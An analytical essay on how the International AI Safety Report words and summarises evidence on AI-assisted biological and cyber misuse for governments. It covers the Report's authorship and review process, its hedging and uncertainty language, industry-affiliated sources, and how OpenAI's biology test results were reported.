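# How the International AI Safety Report summarised biological and cyber misuse evidence for governments

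## The Report, its authors and the governments behind it

The *International AI Safety Report* (the Report) is a series of reviews in which independent researchers summarise for governments the scientific evidence on the abilities and dangers of general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Its Chair is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a winner of the Turing Award. An interim report came out in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. Each has a section on how AI might help people attack computer systems and another on how it might help them misuse biology. Researchers run a study on one of these subjects, the Report's writers describe it in a chapter and compress the chapter into a summary, and ministers then repeat the summary in their own words. How far readers can rely on the ministers' version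 depends partly on who influenced the Report's text, and governments had less influence than the word "international" might suggest.

### From Bletchley to the 2026 edition

In November 2023 the United Kingdom hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. On 1 November the countries present issued the Bletchley Declaration and committed to building a shared scientific understanding of the risks of "frontier" AI, the most capable systems of the day. The next day, in the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the summit's chair announced that those countries had agreed to support an independent report on the subject and that the UK had commissioned Bengio to produce it. The UK government also noted that every country in attendance "welcomed" the plan. They did so before anyone had begun writing the report, so Bletchley does not prove that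 governments accept what the Report later concluded.

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the ground rules on 1 February 2024. It defined the task as a synthesis of existing scientific literature, so the Report's writers run no experiments of their own. It also called for an open process, "subject to any government confidentiality and security classification issues". By then this title had replaced "State of the Science", and the first full edition introduced the present name.

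The number of contributing experts grew with each edition. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) had 75, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) had 96, and the 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) had over 100. The page counts below, calculated from the tables of contents, show that the space given to biological and cyber misuse grew sharply after the interim report and then levelled off.

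| Edition | Published | Experts | Who nominated the advisory panel | Section on hacking | Section on biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim 2024 | May 2024 | 75 | 30 countries, EU, UN | "Cyber offence", about 1 page | "Dual use science risks", about 2 pages |
| 2025 | 29 January 2025 (writing ended 5 December 2024) | 96 | 30 countries, EU, OECD, UN | "Cyber offence", about 7 pages | "Biological and chemical attacks", about 9 pages |
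| 2026 | 3 February 2026 | Over 100 | 29 countries, EU, OECD, UN | "Cyberattacks", about 7 pages | "Biological and chemical risks", about 7 pages |

Writing of the 2025 edition ended on 5 December 2024. In the weeks before publication, OpenAI shared early test results for a new model, o3, which scored far above earlier systems in programming and scientific reasoning. Bengio added a Chair's note asking readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the team wrote its risk assessments. He wrote that no information yet existed to confirm or rule out major new risks from o3.

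Partly for this reason, the team began to issue Key Updates, short reports between full editions. The writers justified the first, in October 2025, by arguing that the field was moving "far too fast for a single annual report", a remark repeated in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, a February 2026 interview with the Chair. The second, published on 25 November 2025, covered technical safeguards and risk management. No further edition or Key Update seems to have followed the 2026 edition. The Australian government's web page *Second key update* (2025), last revised on 1 June 2026, still describes the November paper as "the second of 2".

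The 2026 edition also has a narrower scope than the 2025 edition. It concentrates on "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It still covers biological and cyber misuse, but no longer covers bias, environmental impact, privacy or copyright.

### Who writes and who decides

More than 30 writers, most of them from universities, research institutes and think tanks, draft the text. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl were the lead writers of the 2026 edition, with three chapter leads under them. Bengio and colleagues describe two rounds of review. In the first, outside specialists read early drafts on their own subjects. In the second, the Expert Advisory Panel, the Senior Advisers and reviewers from industry and civil society read a consolidated draft. The writers and the Chair consider the comments and adopt them "where appropriate". No reviewer has a veto, including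 government nominees and companies.

Governments, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominate the members of the Expert Advisory Panel, which helped to shape the scope of the interim report and later commented on the full draft. The Senior Advisers are prominent researchers who are not nominated by governments. In 2026 they included Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell, Arvind Narayanan and the economist Daron Acemoglu.

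Much of the evidence on misuse comes from tests that AI companies run on their own products, and some of these companies also review the report. The interim report's acknowledgements name only UK-based organisations and a few individuals. By the 2025 edition, the industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu. The 2026 edition lists 18 companies, with OpenAI added and Zhipu no longer included. A company may therefore comment on a draft that summarises its own safety tests. It could correct factual errors, but it could also argue for favourable treatment. The main protection against this is the rule that writers adopt comments only where appropriate. Civil-society reviewers in both full editions, among them the Ada Lovelace Institute, RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, provide some balance.

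The UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute), a part of the British government, hosts the secretariat that organises this work, and Mila, Bengio's research institute in Quebec, contributes staff. In a notice accompanying the 2025 edition, the UK government (2025) said it would keep this role until participating countries agreed on a long-term international host. The Report is Crown copyright, and the first two editions have a serial number from a British ministry. However, Bengio thanked the UK government for agreeing that the scientists should have complete independence over the text.

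According to all three editions, the writers, led by the Chair, had full discretion over the content, and the Chair had "ultimate responsibility" for it. If a writer and the Chair could not agree on a sentence, the Chair's view would presumably prevail.

In a disclaimer in the interim and 2025 editions, Bengio states that the text "does not represent the views of the Chair", of any individual writer or adviser, or of any government that supported the work. The 2026 edition changed the phrase to "does not necessarily represent". The new wording is more plausible, because the Chair takes responsibility for the text and praises its rigour in a foreword, so he is unlikely to disagree with all of it. The text does not commit any government under either wording.

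The Report also makes no policy recommendations. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues add that the panel "provided technical feedback only" and endorses no particular policy or regulatory approach. The Report's stated aim is to help policymakers with what it calls the evidence dilemma. Acting early on thin evidence can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed. The Report does not recommend either course, so an official who cites it as grounds for a law, or for the absence of one, is adding their own judgement.

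### What the governments agreed to

The Report is usually compared with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science. The UK government invited the comparison by presenting the Report's guiding principles as "inspired by best practice in similar initiatives such as those of the IPCC". The difference that matters most here is that governments approve the Summary for Policymakers in IPCC reports line by line. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) call this procedure the IPCC's "sharpest independence problem" in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, an article about a separate UN panel on AI.

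Under line-by-line approval, a government that dislikes a finding can press for a weaker verb or a vaguer number before publication, but it will find it awkward to claim afterwards that it never accepted the sentence. Governments do not approve the Report this way. Its writers could therefore state in the 2026 edition, without asking, that state-associated groups use AI tools in cyber operations, which government delegates might well have contested. Any government remains free to disown that statement.

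The nominees' jobs also affect what their presence can mean. In the 2025 edition, some were serving officials, such as those from Kenya's information ministry and the European AI Office. Brazil and Chile chose university researchers, and Japan chose Hiroaki Kitano of the Sony Group. Membership also changes between editions. Bronwyn Fox held Australia's seat in 2025 and Liming Zhu held it in 2026. Neither a professor nor, under this disclaimer, a civil servant binds their government by commenting on a draft. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, the official list of panel members, gives the panel the task of sharing and promoting the findings "in their own countries". This is the closest thing to a government commitment, but it does not amount to approving the report's wording.

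The Report represents a consensus only in a modest sense. Its writers agreed on a description of the evidence, and advisers from some 30 countries could object before publication. The contributors agreed only partially even among themselves. In the 2025 edition they say that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", and hope that the Report will help the world move towards greater consensus. The interim report included a dissent under the heading "Differing views". Ministers wrote forewords to all three editions, in which they welcomed the Report as a whole but did not vouch for specific statements.

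Publicity tends to blur this distinction. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, describes the Report as "backed by" a panel nominated by "more than 30 countries and international organisations". That description is defensible, but the panel's members speak for no government, and shortening it to "backed by 30 countries" would make a claim about governments that the disclaimer expressly denies.

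### The United States in 2026

The phrase "more than 30 countries and international organisations" covers 29 countries and three organisations, which obscures the loss of one country since the 2025 edition. That edition had 30 countries, and the only difference between the two lists is that the United States is absent from the later one. Saif M. Khan of the US Department of Commerce had held the American seat for the interim report and the 2025 edition. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026) gives the lower figure in its abstract, where 29 nations each nominated a representative.

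Bengio confirmed to the press in February 2026 that the United States had commented on earlier drafts but had declined to sign the final version. No government signs the text, so "sign" can only mean agreeing to be named as part of the panel. He gave no reason, and the Department of Commerce did not answer a request for comment. It is unclear whether the administration objected to something in the draft or simply wanted to withdraw from another international exercise.

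Two events later that month make the second explanation plausible but do not prove it. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that on 12 February the United States called the UN's own scientific panel on AI a "significant overreach" of the organisation's mandate and voted against appointing its members. The General Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2. At the AI summit in New Delhi, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said that his country "totally" rejected global governance of AI, according to TAG24's *US "totally" rejects global governance of AI, says Trump tech adviser*. Neither statement was about the Report, which has no governing role.

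The absence changes little about the evidence, because nominees never approved the findings, and Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed the 2026 draft. It matters more for the Report's standing as common ground, because since 2026 nobody can say that advisers named by both Washington and Beijing worked on it until it was finished.

### The basic terms

A handful of words recur in every claim about misuse, and several of them have a narrower sense than in ordinary speech.

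The Report covers only *general-purpose AI*, such as a chatbot that can draft a letter, translate a recipe and repair a spreadsheet formula. This definition excludes programs that do only one thing, such as play chess, and specialised scientific software, even if biologists use it every day.

An *evaluation* is a test of what an AI system can do, usually run before its release. For example, a company might give a new model fifty invented tax returns and have an accountant check the results. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks used to score different systems, such as the same 200 crossword clues for every model. Benchmarks make systems easy to compare, but a high score on crossword clues is weak evidence that a system could help someone write a crossword.

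*Uplift* measures that kind of help as the difference AI makes to people's performance on a task, compared with the tools they already had, such as internet search. Suppose 80 people try to bake a soufflé. Forty may use a search engine, and 12 of them succeed. The other forty may also use a chatbot, and 18 succeed. The success rate rises from 30% to 45%, an uplift of 15 percentage points. Describing the same result as "one and a half times as many successes" makes it sound larger. The comparison group is essential because if the first forty had worked with no help, the measured uplift would have included everything that a search engine could have supplied.

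*Dual use* describes knowledge or tools that can serve both good and harmful ends. For example, a lock-picking course for locksmiths could also train burglars. The interim report used the term in the title of its biology section, and the later editions replaced it with "attacks" and "risks".

*Novice* and *expert* are the terms most likely to mislead. In the 2025 edition, a novice typically has at most a bachelor's degree in the relevant field, and an expert has a PhD or more. Novices therefore include both people with no training and graduates in the field, while someone with a master's degree fits neither label. A result about "novices" may come from people with considerable training, and may not hold for members of the public who have none.

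## How the Report words certainty and marks its sources

Nearly every claim about misuse in the Report carries a hedge, a word or clause that limits the claim, and a minister who repeats the claim without the hedge is making a different claim. The hedges in the biological and cyber sections limit five things: whether something happens, how much of it happens, what the evidence can support, who vouches for the claim, and under which conditions it holds. The Report does not label hedges by type, so readers have to tell them apart from the wording.

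### Five things a hedge can limit

The Report's weakest claims assert only that a capability exists. In the executive summary of the 2025 edition, Bengio writes that recent systems had "displayed some ability" to give instructions and troubleshooting guidance for reproducing known biological and chemical weapons. A reader may infer that testers saw this happen, but the phrase gives no success rate and does not establish that the guidance was complete, that a person could follow it, or that it was better than an internet search. Similarly, when Bengio and colleagues write in the 2026 edition that AI systems "can discover software vulnerabilities", they mean that some systems have done so in some setting. "Could" is weaker still, because it usually marks a use that nobody has observed. For example, the 2025 edition's statement that experts "could potentially use" new protein-design abilities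 for weapons or for defences does not report a case of either.

Some of the Report's phrases indicate the rough extent of a finding. The 2025 edition, for example, says that AI had shown "low to moderate success" in automating attacks on systems and networks. A reader may infer that the systems available by December 2024 failed at much of what testers asked of them, but not what proportion, because the Report defines neither "low" nor "moderate". The phrase also does not mean that the risk is low. The same section notes that benchmark scores usually leave out near misses, in which the AI almost succeeds and a human operator could easily finish the job. Phrases like this go out of date quickly because they describe the systems of one date, whereas a finding that AI can do something usually stays true.

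Phrases such as "remains unclear" and "no clear evidence" mean that the available studies do not settle a question, although readers may easily take them to mean that the answer is no. How reassuring they are depends on how thoroughly the question has been studied. The 2025 edition notes that nobody had published an evaluation of how well novices carry out laboratory work under an AI's instructions, so the lack of evidence offered no reassurance. The 2026 edition cites earlier trials that found little or no effect, though they had few participants. The 2025 edition also reports "no public evidence" that attackers have used AI to automate hidden hardware-level threats, which leaves open whether non-public evidence exists.

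The Report can present a claim about evidence as a claim about ability. The box that opens the 2026 section on cyberattacks states in bold that AI systems "cannot yet execute them autonomously". The evidence given below it is that nobody has reported a fully autonomous attack from start to finish, which is a weaker claim because attacks can go unreported. The body text connects the two with research suggesting that AI systems cannot reliably carry out long sequences of steps, but the box omits the word "reliably".

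When the writers attribute a claim to someone, they assert that someone holds it, not necessarily that it is true. The 2025 section on biology cites two references for the statement that "some experts" believe engineered diseases could be far worse than natural ones, and four for the statement that "many believe" advances in design and production may have made weapons easier to develop. A reader can infer from these phrases that somebody has published the view, but not what share of the field holds it or whether the writers agree. The writers similarly use "reportedly" in 2025 for the claim that state-sponsored groups used AI to support hacking, where they depended on someone else's account.

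A conditional hedge can sound more reassuring than it is. In the 2025 edition, Bengio writes that AI is likely to tip the balance towards attackers "only under specific conditions". The conditions are that either AI automates the tasks needed for an attack without automating the matching defences, or attackers get the best AI while some defenders do not. A reader may infer that the balance should hold if neither condition is met, but not that the conditions are rare. In the same passage, Bengio explains that small firms may be unable to afford AI-based defences and that hospitals and electricity networks may adopt them slowly. If that is right, the second condition already holds for some defenders.

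The Report often puts several hedges in one sentence. The 2025 edition states that AI can help attackers find flaws in source code "to some extent", while traditional methods remain dominant "for now". An accurate paraphrase has to keep both hedges.

### The missing scale

The IPCC ties its uncertainty words to numbers. The guidance that Michael Mastrandrea, Christopher Field and colleagues wrote for IPCC authors in 2010 assigns these ranges:

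| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

A separate scale expresses confidence, from very low to very high. IPCC authors set it by judging whether the evidence is limited, medium or robust, and whether agreement is low, medium or high. They use the probability terms only for findings they can quantify, and can describe other findings by evidence and agreement alone. Writing that uses uncertainty words with meanings fixed in advance is known as calibrated language.

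The opening pages of Bengio's interim report, the 2025 and 2026 editions, and the October 2025 Key Update contain no equivalent key tying words such as "likely" to a probability or a defined level of confidence. The 2025 introduction lists signs of a high-quality source, such as a clear account of its methods and limitations, and warns that in many cases the Report "does not put forward confident views". The 2026 introduction distinguishes loosely between cybersecurity vulnerabilities, which now have "robust empirical evidence", and some other risks, for which the evidence relies on modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

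The 2026 edition nevertheless uses such terms in a table of cyber threats, which rates AI as "very likely" to have contributed to a rise in phishing and deepfakes and "likely" to have contributed to influence operations. Bengio and colleagues base the higher grade on phishing being clearly within AI's abilities and on several sources reporting real use. They base the lower grade on such reports alone. These reasons make clear which term is stronger, but not by how much. An official used to IPCC reports would take "very likely" to mean at least 90%, and nothing beside the table supports or contradicts that figure.

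People can agree on a phrase without agreeing on what it means. In the early 1950s Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, asked his colleagues what odds they had meant when they jointly approved the words "serious possibility" for a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, he wrote in *Words of Estimative Probability* in 1964.

Later experiments found that a key alone does not solve the problem. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, published in 2009 by the psychologists David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por, describes one in which 223 volunteers read sentences from an IPCC report and said what probability each conveyed. Some volunteers saw only the words, some could also consult the IPCC's table, and others saw a numerical range printed inside the sentence. People read high probabilities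 as lower than the IPCC intended and low ones as higher. Their answers also varied with their views on climate change. Printing the numbers in the sentence brought people's answers closer to the intended ranges and to each other.

*The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (2014), by Budescu, Por, Broomell and Michael Smithson, repeated the exercise with about 11,000 volunteers in 24 countries and 17 languages. Most took "very likely" to mean around 70%. Across languages, volunteers again understood the terms better when the sentence included the numbers. Both experiments tested members of the public on sentences about climate, so they do not measure how ministry officials read the Report. They do suggest that a table at the front of a long document would achieve little unless the numbers also appeared beside the words.

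A fixed scale would make the writers agree on what a sentence means. Without one, contributors who disagree can all accept "remains unclear" for different reasons, much as Kent's colleagues accepted "serious possibility". A scale would also let readers compare editions. They can't tell from the current wording how far the "low to moderate success" of 2025 had risen by 2026. Numbers are also easier to translate accurately than adverbs, which matters for a document addressed to some 30 governments.

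On the other hand, a probability has to be based on something. Climate scientists have long temperature records and models that they can run many times. The Report's writers have no series of AI-assisted biological attacks to count, only a handful of trials and some company tests that often omit important details. Any percentage would rest mainly on expert judgement, and officials would probably quote it as though it were a measurement. Bengio also notes in the 2025 edition that key evidence on biological threats is often classified, so the writers could rate only the public part, and an official who had seen the rest might reasonably reach a different figure.

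These objections apply much more to probabilities than to the IPCC's terms for evidence and agreement. A rating such as "limited evidence, low agreement" requires no record of past attacks, and few readers would mistake it for a forecast. The 2026 edition already makes such judgements informally when it calls evidence "strong" or "mixed". One paragraph could define those words and remind readers that the ratings cover only public evidence. That seems better than percentages or the present mixture of undefined terms, particularly for biological risk.

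### What the asterisk marks

The Report has one formal mark, an asterisk after some reference numbers, which shows the origin of a source rather than the certainty of a claim. The 2025 edition uses it for reports published by for-profit AI companies, and for preprints (papers released before peer review) on which at least half the authors list an affiliation with such a company. The mark is "for informational purposes only" and should not be treated as exhaustive. The 2026 edition calls the marked items "industry-affiliated references" and raises the threshold to "more than half" of the authors. A preprint by two company researchers and two academics would therefore have an asterisk under the 2025 rule but not under the 2026 rule.

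The counts below come from the reference numbers cited in each section. Each source counts once, however often the writers cite it.

| Edition | Section | Sources cited | Starred | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Cyber offence | 29 | 9 | 31% |
| 2025 | Biological and chemical attacks | 70 | 10 | 14% |
| 2026 | Cyberattacks | 92 | 32 | 35% |
| 2026 | Biological and chemical risks | 81 | 18 | 22% |

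Companies therefore supply between a seventh and a third of the sources, but these shares understate the companies' importance. Many of the unstarred references in the 2025 biology section concern background, such as past weapons programmes or the screening of DNA orders. The new scores for language models on weapons-related tests come almost entirely from one starred source, in which OpenAI describes its tests of its o1 model. The Report cites this source seven times in the running text of that section. In the 2026 section on cyberattacks, 11 of the 14 sources for the table of threats have a star.

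The mark also misses some industry work. Both editions cite a paper on AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the structure of molecules, without starring it. The missing star fits the 2025 rule, because the paper appeared in the journal *Nature* and the authorship test applied only to preprints. It is harder to explain under the 2026 wording, since most of the authors worked for Google DeepMind or its sister company Isomorphic Labs.

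An asterisk is a good reason to ask who ran a test and what they published about it, but not to discard the result. A company may be the only party able to test an unreleased model or see how criminals use its product. It also has an interest in the outcome, though it is not obvious which way any bias would run, because an alarming result can both invite regulation and advertise how powerful the product is. Sources without an asterisk are not necessarily independent, since academics may depend on a company for money or access to its models, and the Report's asterisks don't mark this.

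### How hedges fare in the summaries

Each full edition states its claims at several levels of detail. The body text has reference numbers, but the "key information" box that opens each section has none, and therefore no asterisks. The executive summary gives each risk a few sentences, and the "key findings" of 2025 or the "key developments" of 2026 condense the claims further. The 2026 edition also has separate summaries for policymakers. Anyone who reads only one of those summaries has to open the full edition to find a hedge that the writers left out.

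The body of the 2025 edition names the two conditions under which AI would favour attackers over defenders, but the summaries leave them out. The box states that AI's ultimate effect on the balance between the two "remains unclear", and the executive summary uses much the same wording. The key findings omit the balance altogether and list AI-enabled hacking among the risks for which evidence "is gradually emerging". Someone who reads only the key findings therefore doesn't learn which conditions to check for in, say, a given country's hospitals.

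General statements of uncertainty last longer. In the executive summaries of both editions, the entries on cyberattacks and biology all end by saying that something remains unclear or is difficult to assess. This is honest, but anyone who quotes only the first sentence will leave out the caveat. A word such as "can" is harder to lose because it is part of the claim itself.

The Report sometimes omits the source of a claim when summarising it. The body of the 2026 edition bases its claim that groups linked to states use AI to improve their hacking on security analyses by AI developers. The Report keeps that attribution in the key developments. In the executive summary, which begins on the next page, it says without attribution that criminals and state-associated attackers "are actively using" AI in their operations. The two passages are consistent, but only the one in the key developments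 would lead an official to ask which companies had made the observation.

The Report's shorter summaries can keep qualifications that longer passages omit. In the 2025 edition's box on biology, AI's instructions "surpass plans written by experts with a PhD", with no qualification. The executive summary, though further from the evidence, restores the word "sometimes".

The highlights and key findings have also changed between editions. In the highlights of the interim report, Bengio writes that AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks could emerge, although their likelihood "is debated among researchers". The 2025 key findings start with the emerging evidence and mention the disagreement among experts two sentences later. In the highlights of the October 2025 Key Update, Bengio reports that companies added safeguards "as a precautionary measure". That phrase is also a hedge, because adding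 safeguards as a precaution does not prove that the companies had found a danger.

### The Chair's note on o3

The Chair's note on o3, which Bengio added after the text of the 2025 edition was finalised, raises most of these difficulties. OpenAI's early results came from tests that included advanced mathematics, abstract reasoning and software engineering. Bengio writes that o3 outperformed many, but not all, human experts on some tests, and that on the abstract reasoning test it achieved what many experts, including him, had until recently thought out of reach. He adds beneath the chart that o3 and some other recent models had benefited from extra computing power and better supporting software during the tests, so the scores do not compare the models alone.

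None of these was a test of hacking or weapons-related biology. Bengio connects them to misuse by pointing out that earlier advances in science and programming had produced more evidence of cyber and biological risks. That pattern is a reasonable basis for expecting more such evidence, but he had no test of o3 itself to support the inference.

Bengio concluded that there was "no information to confirm nor rule out major novel and/or immediate risks". This means that the evidence available in January 2025 did not show whether o3 created such risks. He gave no probability, so his statement is compatible with a chance of 1% or 90% and does not imply that the odds were about even. The nearest equivalent in the IPCC's vocabulary would be "limited evidence" with no likelihood term.

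Earlier in the note, Bengio refers to a lack of "public information" about what o3 could do in the real world, so OpenAI may have held results that he had not seen. The sentence does not define "major" or describe a finding that would settle the question. It also covers only major, novel risks, so it would not apply if o3 made an existing kind of help slightly better. That possibility may be more relevant to biological and cyber misuse, because the body text mostly describes gradual improvement.

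Each half of the sentence is true but can mislead when quoted alone, because the Chair, Yoshua Bengio, had no information either confirming major risks from o3 or ruling them out. He leans somewhat towards concern in the surrounding text, writing that the trends "could have profound implications for AI risks" and calling for new evidence as an urgent priority in the coming weeks and months, though he also says o3's abilities could help to protect against misuse. His reminder that AI had advanced since the team wrote its assessments matters most for phrases that describe degree, such as "low to moderate success".

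Readers who open only part of the 2025 edition could miss the note. In the body, footnotes to the opening boxes on hacking and biology refer back to it. In the key findings and the executive summary, the footnotes are attached to passages about the pace of progress and the evidence dilemma, not to the entries on hacking and biological attacks. An official who read only the summary's paragraph on biological attacks would have no sign that the assessment predated o3. The note also differs in authority from the rest of the text, because Bengio writes it in the first person as Chair and readers cannot assume that all 96 contributors endorsed it.

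In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues cite a later study that supplied part of the missing evidence. In it, o3 did better than most specialists at troubleshooting laboratory work in virology. This is evidence of what the model could do in a test, but they still report "substantial uncertainty" about how such abilities affect risk in practice, partly because weapons production faces material barriers and trials with real people are difficult to run.

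## Biology tests that compare AI answers with experts' answers

Much of the Report's evidence on AI and biological weapons comes from written tests. Testers give an AI system and human experts the same questions about laboratory work or planning, then compare their answers. Nobody handles a pathogen, and usually nobody tries to follow the AI's advice. Researchers rely on such tests partly because a realistic study of weapons work could break national security law or an international treaty, as Bengio and colleagues explain in the 2026 edition. The results are percentages, and their meaning depends on who wrote the questions, who marked the answers and which experts took part.

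### How a test produces its percentage

Testers use two main formats. In a preference test, graders read an expert's answer and an AI's answer to the same question and pick the better one. The result is the percentage of pairs in which graders picked the AI's answer, so 50% means the AI and the experts did equally well. In a scored test, testers mark each answer and compare the AI's score with the experts' score. Here 50% means half the answers were right, which may be far above or far below the experts' score.

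OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), published with two models that anyone can download, describes several scored tests. For one, OpenAI worked with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents in national security work, to write long-answer questions on five stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release. Another AI model, o1-preview, marked the answers against a detailed rubric, and OpenAI checked its marking against a biosecurity expert's judgement. For a different test, scientists with PhDs wrote out 52 procedures they had used in the laboratory, added realistic mistakes and set three questions on each. Twelve other scientists with PhDs sat the test to provide a human score.

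Whether AI or humans score higher can depend on which human score is used. The table gives the comparisons OpenAI published for four tests. Its o3 model was the strongest AI on all four.

| Test | Human comparison | Human score | AI models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, with images (350 questions) | Human average | 40% | All higher |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80th-percentile PhD expert | 63% | All higher |
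| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | Expert consensus | 80% | None higher |
| Errors in published procedures, short answers (108 questions) | Median of 19 PhD scientists | 42% | All lower |
| Errors in published procedures, short answers (108 questions) | Expert consensus | 54% | All lower |
| Errors in unpublished procedures, short answers (156 questions) | 80th percentile of 12 PhD scientists | 36.4% | All lower |

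Tacit knowledge is the practical know-how that people normally learn by working in a laboratory. On the tacit knowledge test, OpenAI's models beat a strong individual expert but not the experts' consensus, so OpenAI could truthfully have reported either result. In the last row, even a strong expert got nearly two-thirds of the questions wrong, so "expert level" need not mean mastery.

### The o1 results in the 2025 edition

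The 2025 edition's newest results for language models came from OpenAI's system card for o1, which describes the company's tests of that model. Bengio reports that evaluators preferred o1's plans for producing biological weapons to PhD experts' plans 72% of the time. They preferred its laboratory instructions to PhD-written ones 80% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-4's. The AI's accuracy at finding errors in laboratory plans rose from 57% to 73%.

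In preference tests, evaluators preferred o1's plans in 72% of comparisons and its laboratory instructions in 80%. Bengio mentions "expert evaluators" but not how many there were, how many plans they read or what instructions they had. Because they were judging texts, the evaluators may have rewarded answers for being clear and complete on paper. They preferred o1's laboratory instructions even though, as Bengio notes, these omitted crucial safety details, which could lead to serious accidents.

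GPT-4, the older model, was already slightly ahead of the PhD experts on this measure, at 55%. That result deserves more attention than the Report gives it. Yet in the same paragraph Bengio writes that, as of May 2024, laboratory plans generated by language models were not significantly better than plans compiled from the internet. An AI can evidently beat an expert's written answer without giving its user much more than a search engine would.

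It is also unclear which model scored 55%. The body text names GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, but a chart in the same section, from the same OpenAI source, compares o1 with GPT-4o, released in May 2024. If GPT-4o scored 55%, the improvement took about four months rather than a year and a half.

The rise from 57% to 73% appears to come from ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test in which the candidate corrects a faulty laboratory procedure. It does not involve experts. Luca Righetti's *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* (2024) examines OpenAI's earlier system card for o1-preview, the version released in September 2024. (CBRN means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Righetti worked for Open Philanthropy, which had funded the benchmark. In that card, GPT-4o scored 57%, a nearly finished o1-preview 74.5% and the final model 81%. The Report's 57% matches the GPT-4o score, while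 its 73% is close to 74.5% and may belong to another version of the model.

Human experts who could use Google scored about 79% on ProtocolQA in its creators' tests, and the finished version of o1-preview matched them. Righetti complained that OpenAI had not stated this. The 2025 edition does not mention it either, so the Report's wording on this test was less alarming than the evidence allowed.

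However, the result depended on the format. OpenAI later turned 108 of the ProtocolQA questions into short-answer questions, which it considered harder and more realistic. On these, even o3, a more advanced model, scored below both the median expert and the expert consensus. The two comparisons used different groups of experts, so they are not strictly parallel, but picking the right correction from a list is easier than coming up with it.

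According to NIST, the American standards agency, the US and British AI safety institutes tested o1's biological abilities before its release by comparing it with four other AI models instead of with experts. The institutes stressed that the comparisons were intended only to show relative improvement. Measuring this answers a narrower question than whether o1 can outdo a PhD scientist, but the result is less likely to mislead.

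### How the 72% result changed in the summaries

The result about weapons plans appears in several places in the 2025 edition, in different words each time.

| Place | Wording | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Body text | "rated superior to plans generated by experts with a PhD 72% of the time" | Numbers of evaluators and plans |
| Bold sentence opening that paragraph | "improving on plans written by people with a relevant PhD" | The percentage |
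| Key-information box | "surpass plans written by experts with a PhD" | The percentage, and that OpenAI had not tested usefulness for novices |
| Executive summary | "sometimes performed better than human experts with access to the internet" | The percentage, the PhD and novices |
| Key findings | "new evidence for potential risks" | The whole comparison |

Bengio overcorrects the box's claim by adding "sometimes", which would also be true of a system that won 5% of comparisons. "Usually" would have been short and accurate. The executive summary usefully adds that the experts had internet access, which makes the AI's result more impressive.

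The treatment of novices is a more serious problem. The International AI Safety Report states in its body that OpenAI "did not assess the models' usefulness for novices", but its box says the models' practical value for novices "remains uncertain". Both statements are true, but an official who reads only the box may think someone tested novices and found mixed results. The executive summary's entry does not mention novices and includes only the general caution that real attempts to build such weapons still require substantial additional resources and expertise.

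The box also opens with the claim that AI is lowering some barriers "for both novices and experts". For novices, the body cites separate tests in which language models helped them develop plans faster than they could with the internet alone. The 72% result does not support the claim about novices, because it shows that evaluators usually preferred o1's plans to an expert's, and as Bengio points out, a novice with a good plan may still be unable to carry it out.

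### The rise from 15% to 80%

The chart in the 2025 biology section plots 11 measures under a title stating that AI has become more capable at "dual-use tasks and biological and chemical weapons tasks". Some lines show the share of questions that a language model answered correctly. Others show how often specialised programs correctly predicted molecular structures, and one shows the share of common virus mutations that a program predicted. All the measures are percentages, so they fit on one axis, but answering questions about weapons and predicting protein structures are very different tasks.

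In the caption, Bengio highlights that language models' accuracy on questions about releasing biological weapons rose from 15% for GPT-4o to 80% for o1. He then warns of a "lack of standardised benchmarks" and says testers calculate accuracy inconsistently. Because of these problems, the comparisons cover few tasks and nobody repeats them consistently.

This warning casts some doubt on the rise. Both scores come from one developer's document, so they are probably more comparable than scores from two laboratories. But they cover only two models and one set of questions, with no expert score for comparison. Bengio does not give the number of questions. If there were 20, the score would have risen from three correct answers to 16, which is a large improvement but weak evidence of how the next model would perform.

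The low starting point is also questionable. Righetti compared two sets of results that OpenAI published on long-answer questions about biological threats. In August 2024, the company reported that novices scored 20–30% with the internet alone and 50–70% with GPT-4o's help. A month later, it reported that GPT-4o alone scored roughly 0%. Righetti acknowledged that OpenAI might have changed the questions or the marking. An AI can also score badly because it refuses to answer, and OpenAI later began to report refusals separately from other failures after outside reviewers recommended it. Some of the rise on the chart may therefore reflect how testers obtained or marked the answers rather than what the models knew.

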